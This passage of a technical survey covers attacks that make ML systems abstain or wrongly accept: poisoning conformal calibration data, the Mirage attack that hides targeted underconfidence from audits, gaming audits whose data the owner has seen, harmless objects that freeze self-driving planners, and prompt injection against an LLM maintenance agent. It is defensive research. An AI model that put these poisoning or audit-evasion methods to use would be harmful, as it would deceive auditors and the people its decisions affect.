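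Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, and they call for guarantees on how often an attacker can force an abstention. Certifying a test set at twice the radius gives such a figure for small changes, but the white square turns black pixels white, a change far outside any radius in the experiments. Lorenz and colleagues also hope for certificates that cover both training and operation, which is the goal of *FullCert* (2024). Detectors of unusual inputs are also at risk, since *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (2024) applies backdoors to them.

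### How calibration data moves a prediction set

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set as well as the training data, and an attacker may be able to access this set too. A prediction set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, regardless of the model's quality, but only if the calibration examples and the new input are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable.

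A small example shows how the guarantee works. Suppose a classifier distinguishes three classes, and each calibration image has a score equal to the probability that the model gives its true label. A high score means a good fit. The nine scores, in order, are:

0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95

With α = 0.2, the threshold τ is the second-lowest score, 0.30. In general, with *n* calibration examples, τ is the score at position α(*n* + 1), rounded down, counting from the lowest. The set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least τ. If all ten images are exchangeable, the true label's score for the new image is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It falls below 0.30 only if it has one of the two lowest ranks, so the set misses the true label 20% of the time.

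Suppose the model gives labels A, B and C probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 for a new image. The set is then A and B. An attacker who can change the labels of calibration images can move the threshold in either direction:

| Calibration data | τ | Set for the new image | Chance that a set contains the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.30 | A, B | 80% |
| One score raised from 0.15 to 0.80 | 0.45 | A | 70% |
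| Two scores lowered from 0.90 and 0.95 to 0.05 and 0.02 | 0.05 | A, B, C | At least 90% |

The attacker can raise a score by changing a misclassified image's label to the model's predicted label. A system that accepts only single-label sets would have abstained on the new image but now returns A, which is a false acceptance if the true label is B. The attacker can lower a score by giving an easy image a label to which the model assigns a low probability. A system that accepts up to two labels would then abstain.

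The coverage guarantee does not protect against inflated sets, since they contain the true answer more often than promised, and an operator who checks only for missed answers would see no problem. If the threshold τ is the k-th lowest calibration score, an attacker who controls k calibration examples can push it as low as they like. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, k is 100.

#### Calibration data from several institutions

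In federated conformal prediction, institutions such as hospitals keep their data and send only scores or summaries of the scores, so a dishonest participant can lie about them. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) considers participants that report scores near zero, the highest possible scores, or scores with added noise. In this work a high score means a poor fit, so scores near zero make the prediction sets too narrow and maximal scores make them too wide.

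Reporting maximal scores has a larger effect than reporting zeros. Suppose ten hospitals with similar patients contribute equally, the target is 90%, and two hospitals lie. If they report zeros, the threshold falls to the honest hospitals' 87.5% point, and the sets contain the true answer 87.5% of the time instead of 90%. If they report maximal scores, the top 20% of all scores are at the maximum, so the threshold is too. Every set then contains every possible answer, which can make a system with a limit on set size abstain on every case.

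*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that is proven to keep coverage close to the target as the amount of data grows. The defence also estimates the number of malicious participants when the operator does not know it. Because the proven bound applies both above and below the target, the defence should limit overly wide prediction sets as well as overly narrow ones.

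### Protecting the average guarantee

An attacker can also alter the new input instead of the calibration data. The altered image no longer comes from the same source as the calibration images, so exchangeability fails. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), the prediction set may then miss the true label or greatly overstate the prediction's certainty, or it may still contain the true label but become too large to be useful.

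*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack designed to produce large prediction sets. Set size is a whole number that tiny changes to the image usually leave unchanged, so an attacker cannot follow its gradient. The attack therefore replaces each label's in-or-out membership with a value that varies smoothly between 0 and 1. It uses the true label's score as the reference point, so it needs the true label but not the operator's threshold.

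*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) presents a defence against inputs altered to exclude the true label from the prediction set. The defence enlarges every set in advance. It calculates the highest score each label could have had before any permitted change, and includes the label if that score reaches the threshold. In the three-class example, if an attacker can lower a score by at most 0.20, the defence keeps every label that now scores at least 0.10. The new image then gets all three labels, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

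The bounds come from randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many noisy copies of an image so that it changes only slowly as the image changes. An earlier method by Gendler and colleagues used only this average, whereas Zargarbashi and colleagues use the whole distribution of scores, which gives tighter bounds and smaller prediction sets. Both methods estimate their scores from a finite number of copies, 10,000 in most of the tests. After a correction for the estimation error, the older method's sets grew to include almost all ten CIFAR-10 classes at large radii, while the newer method's sets remained small.

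For poisoned calibration data, Zargarbashi and colleagues work out the lowest threshold that the original data could have produced if the attacker changed at most *k* examples. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for changed labels, with a target of 90%.

| Labels changed | Coverage, ordinary sets | Coverage, robust sets | Average size of robust sets on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
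| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

Changing one label lowered the coverage of ordinary sets by 2.5 percentage points. With the 100 to 150 calibration images reported for the experiments, a shift of one rank should lower coverage by only about one point.

Robust sets are larger when the attacker can alter the images themselves. They average 1.84 classes if the attacker can make moderate changes to three calibration images, and 7.32 of the ten classes if the attacker can change every calibration image by about twice as much. The sets averaging 7.32 classes contain the true label 99.6% of the time, but they would give a doctor little information.

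These defences protect only against missed answers. Larger sets lead to more abstentions in normal operation, and the guarantee does not stop an attacker from enlarging them further.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lowers the threshold more directly, by having the operator calibrate on deliberately attacked images. It proves that coverage never falls as this calibration attack gets stronger. This is because, as in the three-class example, attacked images tend to have lower scores, which lower τ and let in more labels. An attacker who wants larger sets would do the same thing, but here the operator controls the strength of the attack.

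The effect of adversarial training on the size of prediction sets is less clear. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that adversarial training makes a model less certain and enlarges its sets even for clean inputs. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* proves that adversarial training can make the sets smaller. Both can be true if the comparisons differ. An ordinary model may have smaller sets than an adversarially trained one when the operator calibrates on clean images, but very large sets when the operator calibrates on attacked images, because attacks affect its scores more.

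### Poisoned training data and normal averages

Poisoned training data does not normally break the coverage guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. It can fail if an attacker knows the calibration images and trains the model to behave differently on them than on new ones. The guarantee is also only an average over all inputs. If the prediction sets contain the true answer for 45% of a particular tenth of patients and 95% of the rest, overall coverage is still 90%.

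Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, attack in the room this leaves. Their attacker wants to change the prediction sets of chosen inputs while the predicted labels and the overall coverage remain normal. In the main experiments, the attacker knows neither the victim's model nor the training data, and cannot alter inputs once the system is running. The attack works as follows:

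1. Train a substitute model on similar data.
2. Select a small share of the training images and estimate how altering them would shift the substitute's weights.
3. Alter the images, by up to 16/255 per pixel, so that this shift makes the chosen inputs' sets smaller or larger. Extra terms in the objective keep the predicted label correct and the true label in the set.
4. Get the altered images into the victim's training data.

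A new model trained on the same data may turn out differently, so the attack also optimises against slightly altered versions of the substitute. This changed set size by only one or two percentage points at low poisoning budgets. The estimate in step 2 saves the attacker from retraining the network repeatedly. With 2% of the data poisoned, the faster version took about 19 minutes, while an older, less effective poisoning method took more than eight hours.

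On CIFAR-10, the sets for the chosen images had an average of 2.0 labels. The attack with 2% poisoned data made them 48% smaller, close to the 50% reduction that would have left a single label in each. Replacing the calculated changes with random noise shrank the sets by less than 32%. This comparison is needed because sets chosen for their large size may shrink somewhat whenever the model is retrained. Li and colleagues also enlarged sets on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, where the attack was again more effective than random noise.

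Three defences against ordinary poisoning weakened the faster attack but did not stop it. One trains on randomly altered images, one trains on deliberately poisoned images, and one removes suspicious examples during training. With the simplest type of prediction set, the reduction caused by the attack fell from 46% to between 34% and 39%. With sets already designed to resist altered inputs, it fell from 49% to between 24% and 38%. None of the tests had the attacker adapt to the defence, so the results may overestimate even this modest protection.

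### Certified sets for individual inputs

Defending against Li and colleagues' attack requires a guarantee about each input. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) defines two such guarantees against an attacker who may add, delete or relabel a fixed number of examples. Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition. A prediction set has *coverage reliability* if no permitted poisoning can remove a label from it, and *size reliability* if no permitted poisoning can add one. Coverage reliability thus addresses false acceptance, and size reliability addresses forced abstention.

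The defence splits the data so that each example can influence only a small part of the result. It divides the training images into 100 groups, trains a separate classifier on each, and bases a label's score on the share of classifiers that vote for it. It also divides the calibration images into groups, builds a separate prediction set from each, and keeps only the labels that appear in enough of the sets.

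With 22 calibration groups and a target of 90%, the rule requires a label to appear in at least 18 sets. If a label appears in all 22, an attacker who changes four calibration examples can remove it from at most four sets, which leaves the 18 it needs. With five changes, no label is guaranteed to stay. Adding a label is harder. A label outside the final set is safe from 15 changes if it appears in at most two of the 22 sets, because 2 + 15 is still below 18. The high voting threshold therefore protects better against forced abstention than against false acceptance.

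Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images:

| Data the attacker can change | Number of changes | Sets with certified coverage reliability | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 4 | Over 93% | 0.94 |
| Training | 4 | Over 34% | 3.18 |
| Both | 3 in each | Over 31% | 3.41 |

More than 87% of the sets also had size reliability against 15 changes to the calibration data alone. The protection seems to have almost no drawback except that some sets are empty. The average set size was below 1, which means that at least 6% of the sets were empty, and the system needs a rule for handling them.

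Protection against poisoned training data enlarges the prediction sets much more, to an average of over three labels. Each classifier learns from only about 500 images, so it is less accurate and the classifiers disagree more often. With sets this large, a system that accepts only single labels would probably abstain on many clean inputs. Scholten and Günnemann expect the loss of accuracy to remain a problem on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The certificate in the table covers four changes, far fewer than the 1,000 or so images (2% of the training data) poisoned in Li and colleagues' attack.

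### Detectors that need clean data themselves

Researchers have also used conformal methods to find poisoned examples before training. *RPP* (2026) describes a detector that needs clean calibration data from the same source as the data being inspected. A set of 1,000 clean examples is usually enough, but someone who suspects poisoning may struggle to collect that many. Reducing the set to 100 examples hardly affected the detection rate against BadNets, a standard backdoor attack.

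*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) takes the opposite approach for models that learn from images and their captions. It compares uncertain examples with a reference set of examples that an earlier step marked as poisoned. The general conformal method counts the reference examples that score at least as high as the new one, adds 1, and divides by the size of the reference set plus 1. If four of 99 reference examples score at least as high, the result is 5/100, or 0.05, so the new example looks unlike the poisoned ones.

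This comparison depends on the quality of the reference set. If the earlier step has marked clean examples as poisoned, the scores shift just as they do when an attacker relabels calibration images. Work on conformal detection by Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) addresses reference sets contaminated in this way.

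## Experiments in which the model's owner creates the uncertainty

An institution that trains its own model can make it abstain on chosen people without using a trigger, an altered image or anyone else's data. Rabanser and colleagues developed such an attack, called *Mirage*, and an audit to detect it. Their main example is a dishonest lender that sends unwanted applicants to a slow review instead of rejecting them.

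In the loan experiment, the model predicts whether an applicant will repay. The unwanted group consists of people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who want to borrow for home improvements. A lender might act on the model's prediction only when its confidence is above 0.80. An ordinary model might predict with a confidence of 0.94 that one of these applicants will repay, and the lender would approve the loan. The altered model makes the same prediction with a confidence of 0.60, so the application goes to manual review.

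### Changing a network only inside a chosen region

Rabanser and colleagues first prove that the owner can build such a network from any feed-forward network. The owner picks a range for one or more input features, such as an age between 18 and 35. The altered network gives the same logits as the original unless the input falls within those ranges, in which case it adds a fixed amount to each logit, chosen separately for each class.

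The proof adds neurons to the original network. For a single feature, they work as follows:

1. One group of neurons outputs 0 until the feature passes the lower bound, and a small constant soon after that.
2. A second group outputs the same constant until the feature nears the upper bound, and 0 beyond it.
3. Another neuron adds the two outputs and subtracts nearly twice the constant, so its result is positive only inside the range.
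4. Further neurons carry this signal to the final layer and scale it to the amount the owner wants for each class.

The outputs of such a network are continuous, so the added amount has to build up over a thin strip just inside the boundary. The lemma as stated omits this strip, but the owner can make it so thin that no known applicant falls within it.

Suppose the network gives an applicant a logit of 3 for "will repay" and 1 for "will default", for a confidence of 0.88. Adding 1.5 to the second logit lowers the confidence to 0.62 without changing the prediction. The same addition would reverse the prediction for an applicant with logits of 2 and 1. An owner who wants to keep every prediction unchanged has to split the region into smaller ones with different additions, which takes more neurons.

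Cryptographers already had methods for proving that a company ran a hidden model correctly on a given input, but the lemma shows why such a proof is not enough for an audit. The altered network would pass, because it is a valid network and the low confidence scores are its real outputs. A proof that the owner followed an agreed training procedure would rule out hand-built neurons, but Rabanser and colleagues consider such proofs infeasible for all but simple models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still describes them as an area of first definitions and prototypes. An auditor therefore has to compare the confidence scores with actual outcomes.

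### The Mirage training objective

Hand-building neurons is cumbersome, so Mirage uses training instead. The owner starts with an ordinary model, corrects its calibration with temperature scaling and then trains it further. Outside the chosen region, the training objective is the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high probability for the right class. Inside the region, the objective penalises the model for departing from a target that is close to uniform but tilted towards the right class. With *C* classes and a tilt ε between 0 and 1, the target probabilities are:

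- ε + (1 − ε)/*C* for the true class;
- (1 − ε)/*C* for each other class.

For three classes and a tilt of 0.2, the target probabilities are 0.467 for the true class and 0.267 for each of the other two. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the target. It is zero when the two match, and about 0.43 when the model gives the true class 0.90 and the others 0.06 and 0.04. The owner can define the region by a rule, as with the loan applicants, or by supplying examples.

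Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on five datasets. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, and the target model's confidence in the right answer.

| Dataset and task | Chosen group | Share of data | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, chosen group | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 3 classes | A rectangle within one class | 5.3% | 97.6% → 97.6% | 100% → 100% | 0.43 |
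| CIFAR-100, 20 kinds of object | Willows, within the class "trees" | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 0.19 |
| UTKFace, 12 age bands | White men | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 0.22 |
| Adult, income above $50,000 or not | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 0.55 |
| Credit, loan repaid or not | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.60 |

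The attack barely changed accuracy, even within the chosen groups. The measure of lost confidence was the overlap between the group's confidence scores and everyone else's, where 0 means that one threshold could separate the two perfectly. The overlap was between 0.02 and 0.12 on four datasets and 0.19 on Adult, so a suitable threshold would reject most of the group and relatively few other people. The tables do not give the resulting abstention rates.

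The tilt toward the correct label is essential because without it (ε = 0), the target gives every class the same probability, and nothing keeps the correct label the most probable. Accuracy on the willows then dropped from 92% to 6%, which an ordinary accuracy check would reveal.

### An audit that does not reveal the model

The defence, Confidential Guardian, relies on the poor calibration that Mirage causes. If a model is right about 94% of a group but has a confidence of only 0.60 in those predictions, the auditor can detect the mismatch. The lender may object to handing over the model, so the audit uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The audit works as follows:

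1. The auditor supplies a *reference set*, examples with known outcomes.
2. The lender sends a *commitment* to its model, a coded message that hides the model but prevents the lender from exchanging it later.
3. For each example, the lender proves that the committed model produced the stated probabilities.
4. The protocol sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and computes the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin.
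5. The lender proves whether the two differ by at most a tolerance α in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

During the proof, the lender cannot change a number without the auditor detecting it. For each hidden value *x*, the lender holds a tag *M* and the auditor holds two secret keys, *K* and Δ, such that *M* = *K* + Δ*x*. With *K* = 5, Δ = 7 and *x* = 3, the tag is 26. To pass off the value as 4, the lender would have to produce the tag 33, which requires knowing Δ, and real keys are too large to guess.

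To illustrate the calibration test, suppose a bin contains 300 people from the reference set, for whom the model's confidence is about 0.60. The model is correct for 120 of the 200 ordinary applicants, which matches its confidence, and for 94 of the 100 from the unwanted group. Accuracy in the bin is 214 out of 300, or 71.3%, so the calibration error is 0.113. The error for the unwanted group alone is 0.34, but including the ordinary applicants partly hides it.

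Auditors can also average the errors over all bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. This gives the *expected calibration error*.

| Dataset | Expected calibration error, honest model | Expected calibration error, after Mirage | Error in the targeted bin, after Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 |
| UTKFace | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 |
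| Adult | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 |
| Credit | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest, as an example, a tolerance between 0.01 and 0.03 for the expected calibration error. At 0.03, the Adult and Credit models would pass both before and after the attack, and the models for the other three datasets would fail both times. The targeted bin is much more informative, so the protocol tests each bin separately.

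Testing each bin would still produce false alarms, however. The largest bin error can never be smaller than the weighted average, so the three honest models with an average above 0.03 would also fail a bin-by-bin test at that tolerance. As the researchers recommend, an auditor first has to find out how well calibrated honest models for the same task usually are.

Most of the rise in expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 must come from images other than willows. Willows are only 1% of the images, so changing their confidence can alter the error by at most 0.02, but it rose by 0.116. The extra training probably upset the calibration that temperature scaling had corrected, and a more careful owner might be able to correct it again. The error in the targeted bin is better evidence of the attack itself than the overall rise.

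The proof is practical to run for small models. On a laptop that simulated both parties, it took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per loan applicant, so the full reference set of 9,000 applicants would take about an hour and 25 gigabytes. For the face photographs, the researchers estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes each, or about 18 days and 6 terabytes for all 4,741. They suggest sharing the work among several computers or using a smaller reference set.

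### Where the audit fails

The audit's most serious weakness is that it can find a mismatch only if the reference set contains enough people from the affected group, and the auditor does not know which group the owner has chosen. A smaller reference set makes this worse. The unwanted loan applicants make up 2.16% of the data, which is about 194 people in a set of 9,000 but only 11 in a set of 500.

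Rabanser and colleagues removed increasing shares of the affected group from the reference set and found that detection became less reliable on every dataset. In the hypothetical bin, removing 90 of the 100 unwanted applicants would lower the error from 0.113 to about 0.016. Even with the whole group removed, the real models remained slightly underconfident, probably because the training also lowered confidence just outside the region, but an auditor would struggle to prove manipulation from such a small effect.

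The owner can also make the attack milder. The table shows how the tilt affected the Credit model.

| Tilt ε | Target confidence | Accuracy, chosen group | Error in the targeted bin | Overlap with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 51.3% | 0.025 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 93.7% | 0.114 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 93.7% | 0.073 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 93.9% | 0.042 | 0.49 |

The researchers argue that a milder attack is less useful to the owner because it makes the group harder to separate from other people. This is true, but a lender with a threshold of 0.80 only has to keep scores below it. A target of 0.75 would do that for many applicants and reduce the error in the bin by about a third. An auditor should also check accuracy, since the calibration error was smallest at ε = 0, where the model got nearly half the group wrong.

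Calibration offers even less protection to a group about which the model is often wrong. The model's accuracy on the married professionals in the Adult data was 76%. A model trained honestly would give some of them high confidence and others low confidence. If the owner gave every one of them a confidence of 0.76, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, and a system with a threshold of 0.80 would abstain on the entire group. In the closest experiment, with a target of 0.75, the bin error was still 0.063, so the owner would have to tune the model more carefully than Mirage does. Rabanser's thesis makes the related point that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a model ranks its predictions. To detect this version of the attack, the auditor would have to train an honest model on similar data, or obtain one, and check how many people in the group it could classify with high confidence.

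### Malice or ordinary miscalibration

A failed audit does not prove that anyone manipulated the model, because models that have not been manipulated are also often poorly calibrated where data are sparse, for rare classes, or after the population has changed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failure as a reason to investigate, and acknowledge that their method cannot attribute the calibration error to Mirage.

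A perfectly calibrated model can fail by chance. In a bin of 300 people with a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.028, so the model's measured calibration error would exceed a tolerance of 0.03 nearly three times in ten. A tolerance of three standard errors, or 0.085, would make such failures rare, and the error of 0.113 in the invented example would still exceed it.

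Once chance is an unlikely explanation for the errors, their pattern can help show whether the owner created the uncertainty deliberately. Mirage makes a model underconfident only for the chosen group, and usually around one level of confidence. An auditor could divide the reference set by age, occupation or loan purpose and look for a group with low confidence but high accuracy. Scarce data could easily explain low confidence about a group that the model often gets wrong, but it is a weaker explanation for the Credit model, which was right about 94% of the unwanted applicants and 92% of applicants overall. Testing many groups produces more false alarms, so the auditor should confirm any finding on new data.

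Even then, the pattern is only circumstantial evidence of intent. Training records or internal messages could show whether the lender acted deliberately, but a zero-knowledge audit is designed to keep the training data and the model hidden. A regulator may not need to prove intent, because applicants wait just as long whether the lender lowered their scores on purpose or neglected to check them. The regulator could require the lender to correct the scores in either case.

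### What happens when the owner knows the test

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026), which shares two authors with Confidential Guardian, identified a weakness in many cryptographic audits. An owner who sees the audit data before committing to a model can prepare training data that make the model behave well on those examples and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source. Six of the nine published audit schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable.

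Every cryptographic proof in such an audit can be valid. The owner may even train the model by the agreed procedure, so a proof of training would not expose the attack either. Luck and colleagues tested audits of accuracy, fairness and privacy, not calibration. The same reasoning applies to Confidential Guardian, though, because its reference set is public in the basic protocol. A lender that knew the set in advance could try to keep the model confident about the people in it and make it unsure about everyone else in their group. Rabanser and colleagues noted that data the owner has not seen make the audit stronger but cost the auditor more to collect.

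The remedy is for the owner to commit to the model before the auditor draws a fresh sample. For an accuracy audit with *n* examples and a margin of δ, Luck and colleagues show that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most 2e^(−2*n*δ²). With 10,000 examples and a margin of 0.02, this is below 0.001. The guarantee still allows a passing model to have an error rate up to 2δ above the permitted one. By the same formula, equal certainty about one confidence bin would require 10,000 people in that bin, or 1,600 with a margin of 0.05.

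The owner usually learns the examples during the audit, so the auditor cannot safely reuse them. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data regularly, hiding the data with further cryptography or auditing continuously on customers' cases. The lender also has to keep using the audited model, which it can show by giving each customer a proof that the committed model produced the decision. This seems practical for loans, where a proof takes less than half a second per applicant, but not for photographs, which take over five minutes each.

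*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a theoretical way to reduce the auditor's work, and lists calibration among the properties it could cover. The owner evaluates a large sample, and the auditor checks a small part of it through a series of questions. To distinguish two values that differ by *g*, the owner needs on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations and the auditor 1/*g*. For a difference of 0.02, that is 2,500 and 50, before constant factors. This would help most when an expert has to judge each answer. If the examples come from the real world, the auditor still has to collect about as many fresh ones as before, and must do so after the owner has finished training.

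Practical experience with zero-knowledge audits is scarce. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a framework for running them and applies it to a financial risk model, but leaves industry case studies to future work.

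## Tests on whole systems with a fallback

To measure the harm from forced abstention, researchers have to test a complete system, where an abstention makes a car stop or adds a case to someone's queue.

### Cars that stop for harmless objects

The *behavioural planning* layer of a driverless car's software decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched this layer for cases in which harmless roadside objects make a car stop or give up its route. They call this a *semantic denial of service*, because the program runs normally and only its decision is wrong.

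This is forced abstention in a broad sense, because hand-written rules check whether it is safe to go on, and stopping is the fallback. The rules use no confidence score, and the search gave them the true position and size of every object, so none of the failures it found came from misperception. The attacker cannot tamper with the software and can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, another car or a pedestrian, in places where they are allowed to be.

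The search program, PlanFuzz, is a *fuzzer*, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of varied inputs. Most fuzzers look for crashes. PlanFuzz needs another sign of failure, since a car that stops for a box in the middle of its lane is behaving correctly. Wan and colleagues therefore wrote *planning invariants*, rules based on common driving norms. One of them requires a car that is following a lane to keep going if all stationary objects are outside the lane. The search then works as follows:

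1. Take a moment from a simulated drive and add objects at random.
2. If an object breaks the conditions of the invariant, move it to the nearest permitted place, for example from the lane to just beside it.
3. Run the planning software and measure how close it came to the unwanted decision.
4. Keep the arrangements that came closest, vary and recombine them, and repeat until the software makes that decision or 100 rounds bring no improvement.

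The third step requires access to the source code. Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, treats a lane as blocked if the free width is less than the width of the car, which is 2.11 metres by default. The car drives on whether the free width is 2.50 or 2.20 metres, so its behaviour cannot guide the search. PlanFuzz reads the widths inside the program and can therefore rank the 2.20-metre arrangement as closer to a stop.

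Wan and colleagues tested three planners: those of Apollo 3.0 and 5.0, and that of Autoware, another open-source system. Their evaluation reports 28,789 starting points from 40 simulated drives, although their introduction gives 11,912. They found nine flaws:

| Situation | Software | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
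| Following a lane | Autoware | Stationary objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Moving vehicles in other lanes | Emergency stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | A car close behind | Car stays in its lane |
| Passing a blocked spot by using the opposite lane | Apollo | A vehicle or object in front of the vehicle that blocks the road | Permanent stop |
| Passing a blocked spot by using the opposite lane | Apollo | An object off the road | Permanent stop |
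| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian walking away from the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Junction with stop signs | Apollo | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |

The Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the newest at the time. Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine to overcautious rules. They consider the other, in which an off-road object prevents passing, probably a programming error.

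The lane-following flaw comes from a safety margin. Apollo 5.0 keeps 0.4 metres away from every stationary object. If boxes stand right at both edges of a narrow city lane of 2.7 metres, the program calculates a free width of 1.9 metres and treats the lane as too narrow for a car 2.11 metres wide, although the lane is empty. Autoware's margin is 1.2 metres, so the boxes can stand more than 80 centimetres outside such a lane and still stop the car. At stop signs, Apollo lets all traffic that arrived earlier go first. It counts bicycles up to 5 metres from the centre of a lane as waiting traffic, so a bicycle parked there keeps the car waiting indefinitely.

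PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to rediscover each flaw from a starting point known to lead to it. It took 208 seconds without the measurement in step 3 and 165 seconds without the correction in step 2. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the flaws in 24 hours. Both steps therefore speed up the search, but these times don't measure how many flaws PlanFuzz misses.

For three of the flaws, Wan and colleagues ran the complete driving software in a simulator, including its own perception and control. Autoware stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers confirmed from the code that it would never have moved. Apollo waited indefinitely at an empty junction because of two parked bicycles.

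They also took a real car with a laser scanner to a car park, marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide, and put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. A person drove for safety, and Autoware processed the recording without controlling the car. It detected both objects and chose to stop in every frame, so the flaw does not depend on perfect simulated sensors.

A smaller safety margin would prevent some of these stops but might cause collisions, just as a lower confidence threshold reduces abstentions but allows more errors. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed, since a slow car needs less room, but leave this to future work. The simulations had no remote operator who could have told the car to drive on. The tested versions are old, and the results do not apply to current commercial robotaxis, which have also stopped on clear roads, though outsiders often cannot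 check why.

### ConfGuard: a monitor that hands implausible predictions to a person

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured forced abstention in a system for predictive maintenance, which tries to service machines shortly before they fail. A neural network uses a jet engine's sensor readings to estimate how many operating cycles the engine has left. An AI agent built on a language model takes this estimate, consults the manuals and chooses immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. An attacker might slightly alter the sensor readings or insert instructions into a manual.

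ConfGuard adds two checks. A monitor examines each estimate before the agent uses it and passes implausible ones to maintenance staff. A validator then compares the agent's decision with the one a fixed rule would derive from the same estimate.

The monitor relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life cannot rise, and cannot fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. It takes up to 30 of the latest accepted estimates for the same engine, subtracts the cycles run since each one, and uses the median as the expected value. If the expected value is 80 cycles and the tolerance is 20, the monitor abstains when the network estimates 50. It also abstains if the estimate rises too far, or if the lower end of its conformal interval (a range built in the same way as a conformal prediction set) is too far below zero.

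#### The bound on clean abstentions

The operator chooses a target for the clean abstention rate, in this case 5%. The obvious method is to score many clean readings and set the tolerance so that 5% of the scores exceed it. With a history of five estimates instead of 30, this method led to abstentions on 14.0% of clean test readings. A rejected estimate does not enter the history, so the monitor compares the next one with older data, and one abstention can cause several more. Consecutive readings are also far from independent, because they share 29 of their 30 cycles.

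Arunkumar and colleagues therefore treat the whole life of an engine as a single example:

1. Run the monitor on the clean records of *m* engines, with a range of tolerances.
2. For each tolerance, work out the share of readings on which the monitor abstains for each engine. Add up the shares, add 1, and divide by *m* + 1.
3. Choose the smallest tolerance for which the result is at most 0.05.

The extra 1 stands for a new engine in the worst case, where the monitor abstains on every reading. With 50 engines, the shares can add up to at most 0.05 × 51 − 1 = 1.55, or an average of 3.1% per engine. The method requires at least 19 engines, because with fewer, the extra 1 alone would push the average above the target. A wider tolerance occasionally causes more abstentions, because it changes which estimates enter the history. The calculation allows for this by using the highest share found at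 that tolerance or any wider one.

If the new engine and the calibration engines are exchangeable, the monitor abstains on at most 5% of the new engine's readings in expectation, even if the neural network is poor. On a standard simulated dataset of 100 jet engines and 10,196 readings, the monitor abstained on 2.7% of clean readings. The bound applies to the average per engine, which was 2.3%.

Individual engines can have higher rates, and a tenth of them had a rate of about 7.6% or more. The rate was 8% when Arunkumar and colleagues tested the monitor together with an agent, on readings they chose from engines that had already begun to wear out. They also tested the monitor on an air compressor in the Porto metro, where it abstained on 7.5% of clean readings. The bound did not apply to the compressor because they had records of only two failures.

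#### Forced abstention on 96.1% of queries

The bound offers no protection against an attacker, because altered sensor readings do not come from the same source as the calibration data. Arunkumar and colleagues designed a small change to the readings that pushes the monitor's score above its threshold. The monitor then abstained on 96.1% of queries, or 98.8% with a history of five estimates, which left the agent with almost nothing to do. The attacker needs access to the sensor data but does not have to make a false estimate look plausible.

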